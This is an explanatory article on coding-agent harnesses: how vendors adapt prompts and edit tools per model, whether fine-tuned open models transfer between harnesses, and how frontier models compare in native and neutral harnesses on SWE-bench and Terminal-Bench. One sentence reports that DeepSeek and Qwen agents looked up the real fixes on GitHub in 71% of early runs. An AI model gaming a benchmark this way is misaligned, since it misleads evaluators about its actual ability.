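The developer has to keep the old editor because other models still need it. Warp switches to another model when the chosen one is unavailable, so it had to make both edit formats work together.

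### The cost of a variant for each model

A harness with two edit tools and eight prompts needs continual testing, even if it isn't hard to build. An instruction that improves Claude's performance may worsen a GPT model's, and each new model can have new quirks. Heule and Katz explain that Cursor's error monitoring calculates a normal error rate for every combination of tool and model, because different models make different mistakes.

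Harnesses also have to handle users who switch models in the middle of a conversation. Cursor changes the prompt and tools when this happens, but the conversation history is still full of calls to tools the new model may not have. Cursor tells the new model that it is taking over from another model and shouldn't call those tools. The new model also can't use the old one's cache, so its first turn is slower and more expensive. Cursor tried summarising the conversation when users switched, but the summary could leave out important details, and Cursor generally recommends staying with one model.

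When the user switches models, how a harness should handle saved reasoning depends on the company that made the model. OpenClaw deletes OpenAI's saved reasoning. In its developer documentation (*Preserved thinking*), Anthropic advises against deleting Claude's, because its API ignores any blocks the new model can't read, and the original model can use them again if the user switches back. But if a harness has a different system prompt for each version of Claude, as Cursor does, switching between versions could fail Anthropic's check for changes.

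Even OpenAI gives its models different versions of a tool in its own harness, Codex CLI. A code change titled *freeform apply_patch tool* gave GPT-5 a version of the tool that accepts plain text. OpenAI kept the older JSON version for its gpt-oss models, which can't use the new one.

Some adaptations take less work because they suit every model. Cursor, for example, uses the same shell-like tool names for all of them. If newer models are as robust as Warp found, harness makers may need fewer separate prompts and tools. But the rules for handling saved reasoning have become stricter, and better training won't remove the work of following them.

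These variants also matter when comparing models in a neutral harness. Lee and colleagues run each harness with its default settings, so in OpenCode, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol should get different prompts and edit tools. If one model does better there, part of the reason may be that OpenCode's developers adapted the harness to it better.

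## Open models fine-tuned in one harness and tested in others

OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor don't offer versions of their models from before agent training, so outsiders can't tell how much of a model's trouble in a new harness comes from that training. With open models, researchers can run both the original "base" model and the fine-tuned one in any harness. If both do badly in a new harness, it may just be hard to use, but if only the fine-tuned model does, its training is the likelier cause.

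Thangarajah and colleagues made this comparison with four models of about 30 billion parameters and the two Qwen models they were fine-tuned from. SWE-Lego and Nebius-SWE-Rebench (Nebius) were trained on trajectories from OpenHands, an open-source harness that supplies most of the public training data for coding agents. Shen and colleagues trained SERA in SWE-agent. *Nex-N1* (2025) describes the fourth model, which was trained on a mixture of harnesses and formats.

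The team tested the models in OpenHands, Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-swe-agent. Claude Code and OpenCode have a separate planning phase. mini-swe-agent has about 100 lines of code and gives the model only a shell. The benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human annotators had checked. It is a narrow test because 46% of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django.

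### Four models in four harnesses

Thangarajah and colleagues built DCAS, an interception layer between a harness and a model, to run Qwen models in Claude Code. Like LiteLLM's proxy, it translates Claude Code's requests and the model's replies without modifying the harness. DCAS also records the exchanges for use as training data.

DCAS didn't work with OpenAI's harness, Codex CLI, which uses the company's Responses API. The layer answered every call without an error, but Codex CLI stopped responding after 10 to 18 exchanges and never produced a patch. The results therefore don't cover Codex CLI.

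The table gives pass rates in percent. The numbers in brackets show how many points each fine-tuned model scored above or below its base model in the same harness.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 (+23.6) | 44.2 (+21.0) | 8.4 (−10.0) | 37.6 (+29.6) |
| SERA | 54.2 (+25.2) | 33.4 (+10.2) | 35.8 (+17.4) | 26.4 (+18.4) |
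| Nex-N1 | 50.5 (+21.5) | 50.8 (+27.6) | 26.2 (+7.8) | 15.6 (+7.6) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius | 49.7 (+24.5) | 46.0 (+19.2) | 35.8 (+8.2) | 20.4 (+6.4) |

Most of the declines are gradual. Nebius still works as an agent in every harness, but the share of tasks it solves drops from 49.7% in OpenHands to 46.0% in Claude Code, 35.8% in OpenCode and 20.4% in mini-swe-agent, the harness least like the one it was trained in.

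SWE-Lego solved only 8.4% of the tasks in OpenCode, but for a different reason. It wrote its tool calls in a form that OpenCode's parser couldn't read, so most runs contained no action that the harness could carry out. The model could still fix bugs, since it solved 37.6% of the tasks in mini-swe-agent. Converting its tool calls to a form OpenCode can read might recover much of the lost performance without any training.

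SERA and Nex-N1 failed completely in Claude Code at first because their context was too short. Their developers had fine-tuned them on contexts of up to 32,768 tokens, and Claude Code has a fixed output limit of 32,000 tokens. If a harness reserves that much space for the reply, only 768 tokens remain for the prompt. The researchers fixed the problem by extending the models' context with a technique called YaRN, and the table shows the scores after this fix. Without it, Nex-N1 would have scored zero in Claude Code, the harness where it did best.

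The OpenHands column is less reliable than the others. Its scores for the four fine-tuned models are published figures, while Thangarajah and colleagues measured nearly all the other scores. Nex-N1's developers used their own version of OpenHands and allowed 150 steps instead of 100. They also scored the base model, Qwen3-32B, at 12.9%, compared with 29.0% in the table. SERA's published score may have come from SWE-agent, the harness it trained in. Some of the apparent drop in scores from OpenHands to the other harnesses could come from these differences between the tests.

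### Whether fine-tuning causes the gap

Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the divergence, because the base models' scores vary less. Measured in points, the gap between the best and worst harness is indeed smaller for the base models (21.0 for Qwen3-32B and 13.6 for the other) than for the fine-tuned models (27.8 to 44.2).

But a model that starts at 29% can't lose more than 29 points. In mini-swe-agent, Qwen3-32B keeps only 28% of its OpenHands score, a smaller share than the three models trained from it, Nex-N1 (31%), SERA (49%) and SWE-Lego (71%). In the other pair, the base model keeps a larger share (56%) than Nebius (41%). So fine-tuning may have made Nebius less portable, but there is little sign in mini-swe-agent that it did so to the other three.

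The numbers in brackets are more useful to someone choosing a model, and 15 of the 16 are positive. SWE-Lego trained only on OpenHands trajectories but gained more in mini-swe-agent than in OpenHands, so much of what it learned must be general skill. The Nebius model also learned from OpenHands trajectories, but it gained 24.5 points in OpenHands and only 6.4 in mini-swe-agent, so about three quarters of the benefit didn't carry over. The choice of training harness alone therefore doesn't determine how portable a model will be.

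### Training on a mixture of formats

Nex-AGI tried to keep its model Nex-N1 from depending on one harness. It automatically generated more than 200 agent frameworks, from single agents to hierarchies with 34 parts, and converted the resulting trajectories into seven tool-call formats. The model did as well in Claude Code as in OpenHands, but solved about half as many tasks in OpenCode and fewer than a third as many in mini-swe-agent.

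Thangarajah and colleagues take this as evidence that mixing harnesses in training isn't enough. But results from one model can't settle that, and nobody trained the same base model on an equal amount of data from a single harness for comparison. That version might have transferred even worse. The mixture may also have been less varied than it sounds, because all the frameworks ran on Nex-AGI's own runtime. DeepSeek has since tried training across harnesses with V4.1-Flash.

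Nex-AGI also tested a larger version, based on DeepSeek-V3.1, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. *Nex-N1* reports scores of 63.5% in OpenHands, 62% in Claude Code and 51.2% in Terminus 2, a harness for terminal tasks. Training added 19.0 points to the base model's score in OpenHands and 8.2 points in Terminus 2. These figures are rough because they come from only 100 tasks, but they show the same pattern, in which the gain shrinks in another harness but doesn't disappear.

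In the same test, another company's model, MiniMax M2, scored 64.5% in Claude Code and zero in OpenHands. It failed in OpenHands because it kept looking for the code in a folder called `/workspace`, although its instructions specified `/testbed`.

### Planning as the explanation

Thangarajah and colleagues suspected that the models mainly lacked familiarity with how each harness plans its work. To test how much planning matters, they ran another model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, in Claude Code with plans from different sources. In one condition, the model first wrote its own plan of at most eight steps, without changing any code, and then carried it out. In others, a stronger model wrote the plan.

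| Source of the plan | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No plan | 42.8 |
| The model itself | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2 or 56.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8 |

Opus has two scores, 54.2% when Claude Code couldn't pass minor jobs to other models and 56.0% when it could. Sonnet's plans helped the smaller model more than Opus's did, although Opus is stronger than Sonnet. The researchers suggest that Opus may have assumed abilities the smaller model didn't have.

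The 15-point gain is larger than many of the declines in the first table, but it doesn't show that planning habits caused those declines. Sonnet, the planner, could explore the code for up to 500 turns before the smaller model started its 100, so it might have found the bug and described the fix. In that case, much of the gain came from Sonnet's debugging. If unfamiliar planning conventions caused the declines, a good plan should help more in an unfamiliar harness than in a familiar one, but the experiment used only one harness, so it wasn't a test of this. When Nebius and Nex-N1 wrote their own plans in Claude Code and OpenCode, they gained only about 2 points.

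The researchers then tried to train the model to plan. They ran GLM-4.7, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in Claude Code on about 5,000 GitHub issues and kept 576 runs in which it wrote a plan and then fixed the issue. They trained one copy of Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B on the planning phase alone and another on both the planning and the execution.

| Version, tested in Claude Code | No plan (%) | Own plan (%) |
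|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.8 | 48.2 |
| Trained on plans | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| Trained on plans and execution | 52.8 | 55.8 |

Training on plans alone raised the score by 11 points even when the model wrote no plan. Thangarajah and colleagues infer that the model had learned Claude Code's implicit planning, such as how large to make each step and when to start editing. Only the second copy did better with a written plan, and they attribute this to it having seen plans carried out.

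The data fit this account, but they also fit others. The planning phase produced about 25 training examples per issue, because GLM-4.7 explored the code before it wrote a plan. The copy trained on "plans" therefore also practised using Claude Code's tools. The researchers acknowledge that they had no control that separated planning from general exposure to successful work. A written plan raised the second copy's score by 3 points, or 15 tasks out of 500, which is weak evidence for a distinction between two kinds of planning.

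They also tested the copy trained on plans and execution in two harnesses it had never seen:

| Harness | No plan: before → after (%) | Own plan: before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42.8 → 52.8 | 48.2 → 55.8 |
| OpenCode | 46.0 → 47.6 | 47.4 → 49.4 |
| mini-swe-agent | 35.4 → 39.2 | 37.2 → 42.4 |

The researchers report gains of 3.4 points in OpenCode and 7.0 in mini-swe-agent, but those figures compare the trained model given a plan with the untrained model given none. When both models are given a plan, the gains are 2.0 points in OpenCode and 5.2 in mini-swe-agent, compared with 7.6 in Claude Code.

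This is better evidence than the first table that fine-tuning ties a model to a harness, because one team measured the same model before and after training. Without a plan, the model scored 3.2 points higher in OpenCode than in Claude Code before training. After training in Claude Code, it scored 5.2 points lower in OpenCode than in Claude Code. But its scores didn't fall in either of the new harnesses. It also did slightly better in a newer release of Claude Code than in the one it trained in, despite changes to the tool schemas, so updates to a harness need not undo the training.

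### Lost gains and real harm

A fine-tuned model can do worse in a new harness than in the one it was trained in and still beat its base model there. The user then loses some of the benefit of training but has no reason to go back to the base model. Training has done harm only if the fine-tuned model does worse than its base model in the same harness, which happens once in the first table, to SWE-Lego in OpenCode.

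*CoTrace* (2026) describes a system that alternates between improving a harness and training a model for it. Its researchers started with a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, and a set of terminal tasks. Fine-tuning and harness changes together raised the number of solved tasks from 78 to 88 out of 102. A version trained with RL reached 90. The researchers then tested each model in mini-swe-agent and in its paired harness on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug-fixing tasks not used in training.

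| Model | mini-swe-agent: solved (%) | No patch | Paired harness: solved (%) | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 34.7 | 108 | 37.3 | 59 |
| Fine-tuned | 24.7 | 155 | 35.0 | 64 |
| RL | 36.7 | 84 | 41.0 | 36 |

In mini-swe-agent, the fine-tuned model scored 10 points below its base, mainly because more than half of its runs ended without a patch. When it did submit a patch, it was correct 51% of the time, compared with 54% for the base model. Badly formatted commands ended 57 of its runs and 55 of the base model's, so other failures, such as running out of steps, must account for most of the 10-point gap.

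The fine-tuned model recovered to 35.0% in its own harness, slightly below the base model's 37.3%, though a difference that small could be chance. The paired harness removed most of the harm, but fine-tuning produced no gain on this benchmark in either harness. The three paired harnesses also weren't identical, so part of each improvement may come from a better harness.

The RL model may have done well in mini-swe-agent because it had practised something very similar. The prompt used for RL told the model to explain its reasoning and then run exactly one shell command per turn, and mini-swe-agent asks for nearly the same thing. Only 15 of the RL model's runs ended in format errors. Because of this similarity, the table isn't strong evidence that RL makes models more portable than fine-tuning does.

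Smaller changes to a harness can be harmless. During the terminal-task training, one round of fine-tuning added 4 solved tasks in the old version of the harness and 4 in the new one. Mixing data from different versions worked less well. In three rounds of training on 149 to 308 trajectories pooled from competing versions, the model never improved enough for the researchers to keep the update. Training on 30 to 50 trajectories from the chosen version produced two updates that together added 6 solved tasks. The two sets of data also differed in other ways, such as how many examples came from the same task, and the researchers ran each experiment only once.

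*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models without a harness. Others had trained these models on SWE-bench-style trajectories. The models had to write, complete or repair single methods in Django's code and solve a set of self-contained programming problems. In 18 of 28 comparisons, the trained model did worse than its base model.

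Most of these differences were small, and the researchers ran each test only once. Two models did much worse, with OpenHands LM 32B falling from 47.4% to 13.9% on repairs and SWE-agent-LM-7B falling from 52.9% to 5.9% on writing methods. They were also the only two that sometimes failed to follow the instructions. The tasks changed along with the harness, so the results can't show which change caused the drops, but they do show that agent training can make a model worse at ordinary coding requests.

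### A controlled experiment in a simulated household

Kim and colleagues could separate these effects because they controlled both the training and the harness. They used a version of ALFWorld, a household simulator in which a model does chores such as heating a mug and putting it on a table. They trained two small Qwen models with RL in three versions of a harness. The sparse version gave each tool a one-line description. The middle version also listed the tools that would work at each step. The rich version added full descriptions and a reminder of what the agent was carrying.

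The researchers then changed the tools but kept the chores the same. In one test they renamed all 13 tools, and in another they also merged them into 5. The table shows success rates for the larger model (7 billion parameters) after GRPO training.

| Harness | Original tools (%) | Renamed (%) | Merged (%) | Untrained model, merged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 55.6 | 54.3 | 2.7 | 13.5 |
| Middle | 76.2 | 78.2 | 63.6 | 26.6 |
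| Rich | 77.9 | 74.8 | 53.0 | 35.8 |

Changing only the names made little difference. Merging the tools made the model trained in the sparse harness much worse than an untrained one, even though the prompt described the new tools. In the other two harnesses, the trained model lost part of its gain but stayed well ahead of the untrained one.

A model trained in the sparse harness had learned to move to a countertop by writing `Go(receptacle="countertop 1")`. The merged version required `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="countertop 1")`, but the model wrote `GoTo("countertop 1")`, which wasn't valid in either version. It had stopped using the old format but hadn't read the new one carefully enough to follow it. The model was trained with GiGPO, an algorithm that also gives credit to individual steps, and 81% of its calls in the sparse harness were invalid after the merger.

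A better harness doesn't necessarily help a model that trained without it. When Kim and colleagues moved the GRPO model from the sparse harness to the rich one after training, it scored 55.4%, about the same as before. A model trained in the rich harness scored 77.9%, 22.5 points higher. For the middle harness, the difference was 20.7 points. With GiGPO, both differences shrank to less than 5 points for the larger model but were still about 14 points for the 3-billion-parameter model. How much a model depends on its training harness can therefore vary with the training algorithm and the model's size.

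Kim and colleagues also found that the smaller model sometimes needed a more informative harness to learn anything. When they trained it only on chores of medium difficulty, it stayed at 1.3% in the sparse harness but reached 69.7% in the rich one.

These are small models doing simple chores, and the simulator could show the agent exactly which tools would work next, which a coding harness usually can't do. The researchers did find a similar pattern in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where they split one general `Click` tool into five. A GiGPO model's success rate fell from 54.7% to 33.5% in a sparse harness, but only from 65.3% to 61.9% in one that also displayed the options the agent had selected.

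More training in the new harness can recover part of the lost performance. Kim and colleagues took the smaller GiGPO model trained in the sparse harness and trained it further in the rich one, with a fifth of the original amount of training. Its success rate rose from 67.6% to 75.9%, compared with 82.1% for a model trained in the rich harness from the start.

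## Frontier models moved between native and neutral harnesses

People who build coding agents disagree about whether native harnesses are better. The essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR, an AI evaluation organisation, underrates models because it tests them in its own harness, which is "almost certainly worse" than Claude Code and Codex. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that neither product beat its usual harnesses with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

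In *Agent Harness Engineering*, Osmani (2026) takes nearly the opposite view from the essay, arguing that a model's best harness isn't necessarily the one it was trained in. He points out that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Opus 4.6 scored far lower in Claude Code than in a custom harness. Two 2026 experiments tested the question more carefully by running the same models on the same tasks in different harnesses.

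### Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on private tasks

Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Agent SDK, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's SDK for Codex, and both models in deepagents, a neutral harness. Each model attempted 80 tasks twice in each of its two harnesses, with a 20-minute limit per attempt. The models are unlikely to have seen the answers, because 61 tasks came from private codebases and the other 19 were programming-contest problems published after the models' training data ended.

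| Model | Native harness (%) | deepagents (%) | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8 | 50.0 | −1.25 | −10.0 to +7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6 | 54.4 | +1.25 | −4.4 to +6.9 |

Neither native harness had a clear advantage, but the intervals are wide. For Opus, the results are compatible with anything from a 10-point disadvantage in Anthropic's harness to a 7.5-point advantage.

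The average for Opus combines opposite results on two types of task. Opus solved more of the repository tasks in deepagents (46.7%) than in the native harness (37.7%), but fewer of the contest tasks (60.5%, compared with 84.2%). Arjmandi calculated that a contrast this strong would arise by chance about 0.3% of the time if the type of task made no difference. But Arjmandi chose this division of the tasks after seeing the results, and there were only 19 contest tasks. GPT-5.5 showed no such pattern. It solved every contest task in both harnesses, and its repository scores differed by 1.6 points.

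Arjmandi also chose the 80 tasks based on how both native combinations had done on a larger collection of 256. Arjmandi kept the 24 tasks that only one combination had solved and added 28 that both had solved and 28 that both had failed. This saves money, because a task that every agent solves can't reveal a difference between harnesses. But it raised the share of tasks that only one combination had solved from 9% to 30%, so the scores don't show how the harnesses would compare on an ordinary mix of work.

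The harnesses differed more clearly in speed. With Opus, the median completed run took 392 seconds in the native harness and 596 in deepagents, which also made about twice as many tool calls. The time limit stopped 32 of the 160 Opus runs in deepagents but one in the native harness. Arjmandi graded whatever code existed at that point, and 11 of the 32 passed. Deepagents might have scored higher with more time.

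Arjmandi corrected the cost figures after the first version of the paper because the software that recorded token use had counted cached tokens twice for deepagents. If a run sent 1,000 input tokens, including 900 read from the cache and 50 written to it, the software recorded 1,950.

After the correction, each solved task with Opus cost $5.07 in deepagents, which was 1.3 to 1.6 times the native harness's $3.10 to $3.79, depending on how Arjmandi priced the tokens. With GPT-5.5, each solved task cost $3.39 in deepagents, 1.2 times the native harness's $2.88.

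The GPT-5.5 estimate agrees with OpenAI's charges to within 4%, but the Opus estimate is too uncertain to establish which harness was cheaper. Anthropic charged $989, and Arjmandi could account for only $701, probably because 58 runs ended without recording their token use. Per solved task, deepagents would cost 0.7 times as much as the native harness if the missing $288 all went on native runs, and 2.3 times as much if it all went on deepagents runs.

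### Seven models, with reruns for comparison

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-swe-agent and OpenCode, then repeated many of the runs without changing anything. An agent that attempts the same tasks twice in the same harness usually solves a slightly different set each time, so a difference between harnesses would be convincing only if it was larger than the difference between two runs of the same model in the same harness.

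Their main test used 45 of the hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks, which annotators had judged would take a person more than an hour. Four of the models also attempted 447 of the remaining tasks. Liu and Han cut off the agents' internet access after finding that DeepSeek and Qwen models had looked up the real fix on GitHub in 71% of early runs.

Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model of the seven that ran in its native harness in the main comparison:

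| Tasks | Claude Code | mini-swe-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 hard tasks: number solved | 36, 37, 36 (three runs) | 37 | 38 |
| 391 other tasks: pass rate (%) | 95.1 | 93.1 | 93.4 |

The second row covers the tasks that Opus 5.5 attempted in all three harnesses. Claude Code's lead of about 2 points isn't statistically significant once Liu and Han correct for multiple comparisons, and their 90% intervals for the lead range from 0 to 4 points. There was little room for a larger lead, because the model solved over 93% of these tasks in every harness. Of the 391 tasks, 373 had the same outcome in all three.

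No harness was consistently best for the other models. Across all seven models on the hard tasks, each harness scored highest with two models, and Claude Code and mini-swe-agent tied on the seventh. The three harnesses' average scores were within 1.5 points of each other. Liu and Han also tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash in DeepSeek's own harness, where it solved 21 of the 45 tasks, compared with 19 to 23 in the other three.

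These models' results seem to depend less on the harness than those of the older open models. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved between 66.6% and 71.5% of the larger set of tasks in all three harnesses. Thangarajah and colleagues' base model, a Qwen model of similar size, solved almost twice as many tasks in Claude Code as in mini-swe-agent, though the two experiments had different settings.

But similar scores don't show that training in a native harness has no effect, because Opus could gain about as much from mini-swe-agent's simpler design as from any habits it learned for Claude Code.

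### Why 45 tasks are too few

A typical rerun changed the outcome of 13% of the hard tasks, from pass to fail or fail to pass. Switching harnesses also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%.

The two equal figures don't by themselves rule out a harness effect. Changes between reruns go in both directions and mostly cancel out, whereas changes between harnesses could all favour one of them. To see how much evidence that would be, suppose two harnesses give different outcomes on 13% of the 45 tasks, or about 6. If neither harness is better, each of those tasks is equally likely to favour either one. The probability that all six favour the same harness is

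$$p = 2 \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^6 = \frac{1}{32} \approx 0.03$$

This exact two-sided p-value is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05. To pass the test, a harness would have to win all six of these tasks, which would give it a 13-point lead. If it won five and lost one, it would still lead by 9 points, but the p-value would be 0.22. If the harnesses differed on only five tasks, no result could reach the threshold.

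Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a real difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time.

They also checked whether particular harnesses consistently did better on particular tasks. With the two Qwen models, they found 12 cases in which two harnesses got different results on a task in both the first and the second run. The same harness did better both times in 5 of these cases, and the better harness changed in the other 7, about what chance would produce.

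Even a large set of tasks can give a misleading comparison of harnesses if researchers run it only once. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's first run on the larger set, its scores in all three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-swe-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

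### Two models for which the harness mattered

Qwen3.8-27B did clearly worse in OpenCode than in the other harnesses. On the larger set of tasks, it solved 70.1% in OpenCode, 78.2% in Claude Code and 79.3% in mini-swe-agent.

Much of this gap seems to come from a limit on the length of a single response. When the model reached the limit mid-reasoning, Claude Code prompted it to continue, but OpenCode didn't. The limit ended 34 runs in OpenCode, 33 of which failed, but only one of the 52 runs it interrupted in Claude Code. When Liu and Han excluded tasks on which either harness had hit a limit or lost a run, OpenCode's deficit fell from 7.9 to 3.4 points against Claude Code and from 9.2 to 4.6 against mini-swe-agent.

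Liu and Han then tried two fixes on affected tasks. Raising OpenCode's response limit from 32,000 to 131,000 tokens increased the number of successful runs from 86 to 99 out of 146. Adding Claude Code's request to continue raised the pass rate on a smaller group of tasks from 58.5% to 63.4%. Neither improvement was statistically significant, so the response limit is the most likely cause but has not been confirmed.

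DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did best in OpenCode, where it solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each of two runs. In mini-swe-agent it solved 21 and 20, an average difference of 14 percentage points. On the larger set, its scores in the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart. A developer who chose OpenCode for its results with DeepSeek could therefore be disappointed with Qwen, or even with DeepSeek on easier tasks.

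### Claude Code without its edit tools or shell

Liu and Han also removed some of Claude Code's own tools. This bears on Anthropic's statement that Claude uses trained-in tool schemas more reliably than custom ones. They used Claude Opus 5 on the 45 hard tasks:

| Version of Claude Code | Tasks solved out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Normal (three runs) | 36, 35, 35 |
| No file-editing tools (two runs) | 36, 37 |
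| No shell | 34 |
| Release from a year earlier | 34 |

Without the editing tools, Opus changed files through shell commands and solved just as many tasks, at about the same cost. Without the shell, it could edit files but not run the tests, and it still solved 34 tasks. It wrote nearly twice as much reasoning in those runs, perhaps to make up for not being able to check its work.

Opus 5 therefore doesn't need Claude Code's editing tools to do well on these tasks. The tools could still provide a small benefit that 45 tasks wouldn't reveal, and the rest of the harness, including most of the prompt, stayed the same. The result may not apply to weaker models. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four open models in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. They found that models good at shell commands could work well with only a shell, often at much lower cost, while those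 worse at shell commands did better with dedicated tools.

### Differences in cost

Harnesses with similar pass rates can have very different costs. In Liu and Han's first run, an attempt at a hard task with GLM-5.3-Flash cost 3.2 times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, and in the second run it cost 4.0 times as much. The model succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code and 36 in OpenCode, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With Opus 5.5, the costs were almost the same, at $0.42 per attempt in Claude Code and $0.39 in each of the other two harnesses.

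Some of the tokens a model uses come from the system prompt and tool definitions, which the harness sends with every call. These take up about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-swe-agent. The number of remaining tokens depends on how much of the conversation the harness keeps and how many steps the model takes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps per task in mini-swe-agent and 104 in Claude Code, so it used the most tokens in mini-swe-agent, even though that harness has the shortest prompt.

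*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports a much larger difference in token use. Vats and Golev ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 once on each of 50 terminal tasks in three open-source harnesses: Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands. Each model's pass rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points across harnesses, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. With Qwen, OpenCode used 1.15 million per solved task and Goose used 28,000.

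The 40-fold figure probably overstates the real difference, because Vats and Golev relied on the harnesses' own token counts. Goose solved 24 of the 50 tasks with Qwen, so its count comes to about 675,000 tokens, or 13,500 per task. It averaged 18 turns per task, so that is 750 tokens per turn, fewer than in mini-swe-agent's short preamble alone. Goose's count may therefore leave out text that it sent repeatedly.

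For the other two harnesses, Vats and Golev added cached tokens to the prompt tokens. If the prompt total already included the cached tokens, this would count them twice, which is the mistake Arjmandi had to correct. Vats and Golev say token accounting may have contributed to the gap.

### Larger gaps on Terminal-Bench

Public leaderboards show much larger differences in pass rate. A blog post, *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), compares six harnesses running Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Code is last with 58.0% and ForgeCode, a third-party harness, is first with 81.8%. The post concludes that Anthropic makes "one of the weakest harnesses" for its own model. Codesota's *ForgeCode / Claude Opus 4.6*, a copy of the leaderboard entry from late April, lists ForgeCode's score as 79.8%.

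Faults in the benchmark account for part of Claude Code's low score. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench fixed problems in 28 of the 89 tasks, such as instructions that didn't match the tests (Terminal-Bench, 2026). The fixes raised the score of Claude Code with Opus 4.6 by about 12 points, the largest gain among the combinations compared. That is about half of its 24-point gap with ForgeCode, although ForgeCode's score might have risen too.

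Some faults affected Claude Code in particular. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that the Chinese company Z.ai found Claude Code crashing because the test machines lacked a program. Z.ai's repairs to the machines raised Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. Vats and Golev cite almost the same gap, from 52.1% to 57.8%, between two harnesses running Opus 4.5, so missing software could be mistaken for a difference in harness design.

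Different teams submitted the Opus 4.6 entries, and each could adjust its harness to the benchmark's public tasks first, so a high score might reflect that preparation as well as a better harness. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) reports a lower score for Opus 4.6 in the paper's own custom harness, 62.2% averaged over five attempts at each task.

Osmani's other example is an agent that rose from the top 30 to the top 5 after its developers changed only the harness. A change in rank is hard to interpret because a gain of a few points can move an entry up many places when many entries have similar scores.

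The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard allows a fairer comparison because a member of the benchmark's team ran every entry. Six models appear both in their native harness and in Terminus 2, the benchmark's neutral harness. The table gives their pass rates with the leaderboard's margins of error.

| Model | Native harness (%) | Terminus 2 (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4 ± 2.2 | 78.2 ± 2.4 | +5.2 |
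| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1 ± 2.0 | 80.4 ± 2.3 | +2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9 ± 2.5 | 74.6 ± 2.4 | +4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7 ± 2.7 | 66.1 ± 2.7 | +3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7 ± 2.9 | 70.3 ± 2.9 | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3 ± 2.7 | 74.4 ± 2.6 | −8.1 |

The four models from OpenAI and Anthropic all did better in their native harness, by 2.7 to 5.2 points. This is the best evidence that native harnesses have an advantage, but it isn't strong. The error margins overlap for three of those four models, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro did much worse in its native harness than in Terminus 2.

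Speed may explain much of the native advantage. Buchanan and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex CLI than in Terminus 2 under the benchmark's normal time limits. Most of that gap disappeared when they allowed up to 32 times as long. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. The models could solve most of the same tasks in the neutral harness but needed longer, as Opus did in deepagents. It is unclear whether Codex CLI is faster because OpenAI trained the models to use it or because it is more efficient with any model.

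Newer results give no sign of a large gap between harnesses for GPT-6 Astra. It scored 87.4% in Codex CLI according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, and 87.3% in Terminus 2 according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026). But these are separate leaderboards, and the testers may have used different machines or time limits. The first results from Terminal-Bench 3.0 don't allow this comparison, because they include OpenAI's and Anthropic's models only in their own companies' harnesses.

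Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records accuracy and cost on several agent benchmarks. They argue that in some cases it makes nearly as much sense to ask which harness someone is using as which model. Liu and Han's exceptions fit this view, but on average they found that switching models changed twice as many outcomes as switching harnesses.

### Working with a user

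In both experiments, the agent received a complete task and worked alone until it finished or ran out of time, and hidden tests graded the code. Someone using Claude Code or Codex CLI often starts with a vague request, answers questions, changes their mind and reviews the work. A model might handle this better in its native harness even if it solves no more benchmark tasks there. For example, a model trained with a harness's planning tool might write plans that are easier to correct, and the experiments wouldn't have measured that.

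Arjmandi turned off the native harnesses' approval and sandboxing features so that all the agents would work under the same restrictions. This makes the comparison fairer, but it excludes behavior a user would notice, such as how often the agent asks for permission and whether it asks at sensible moments.

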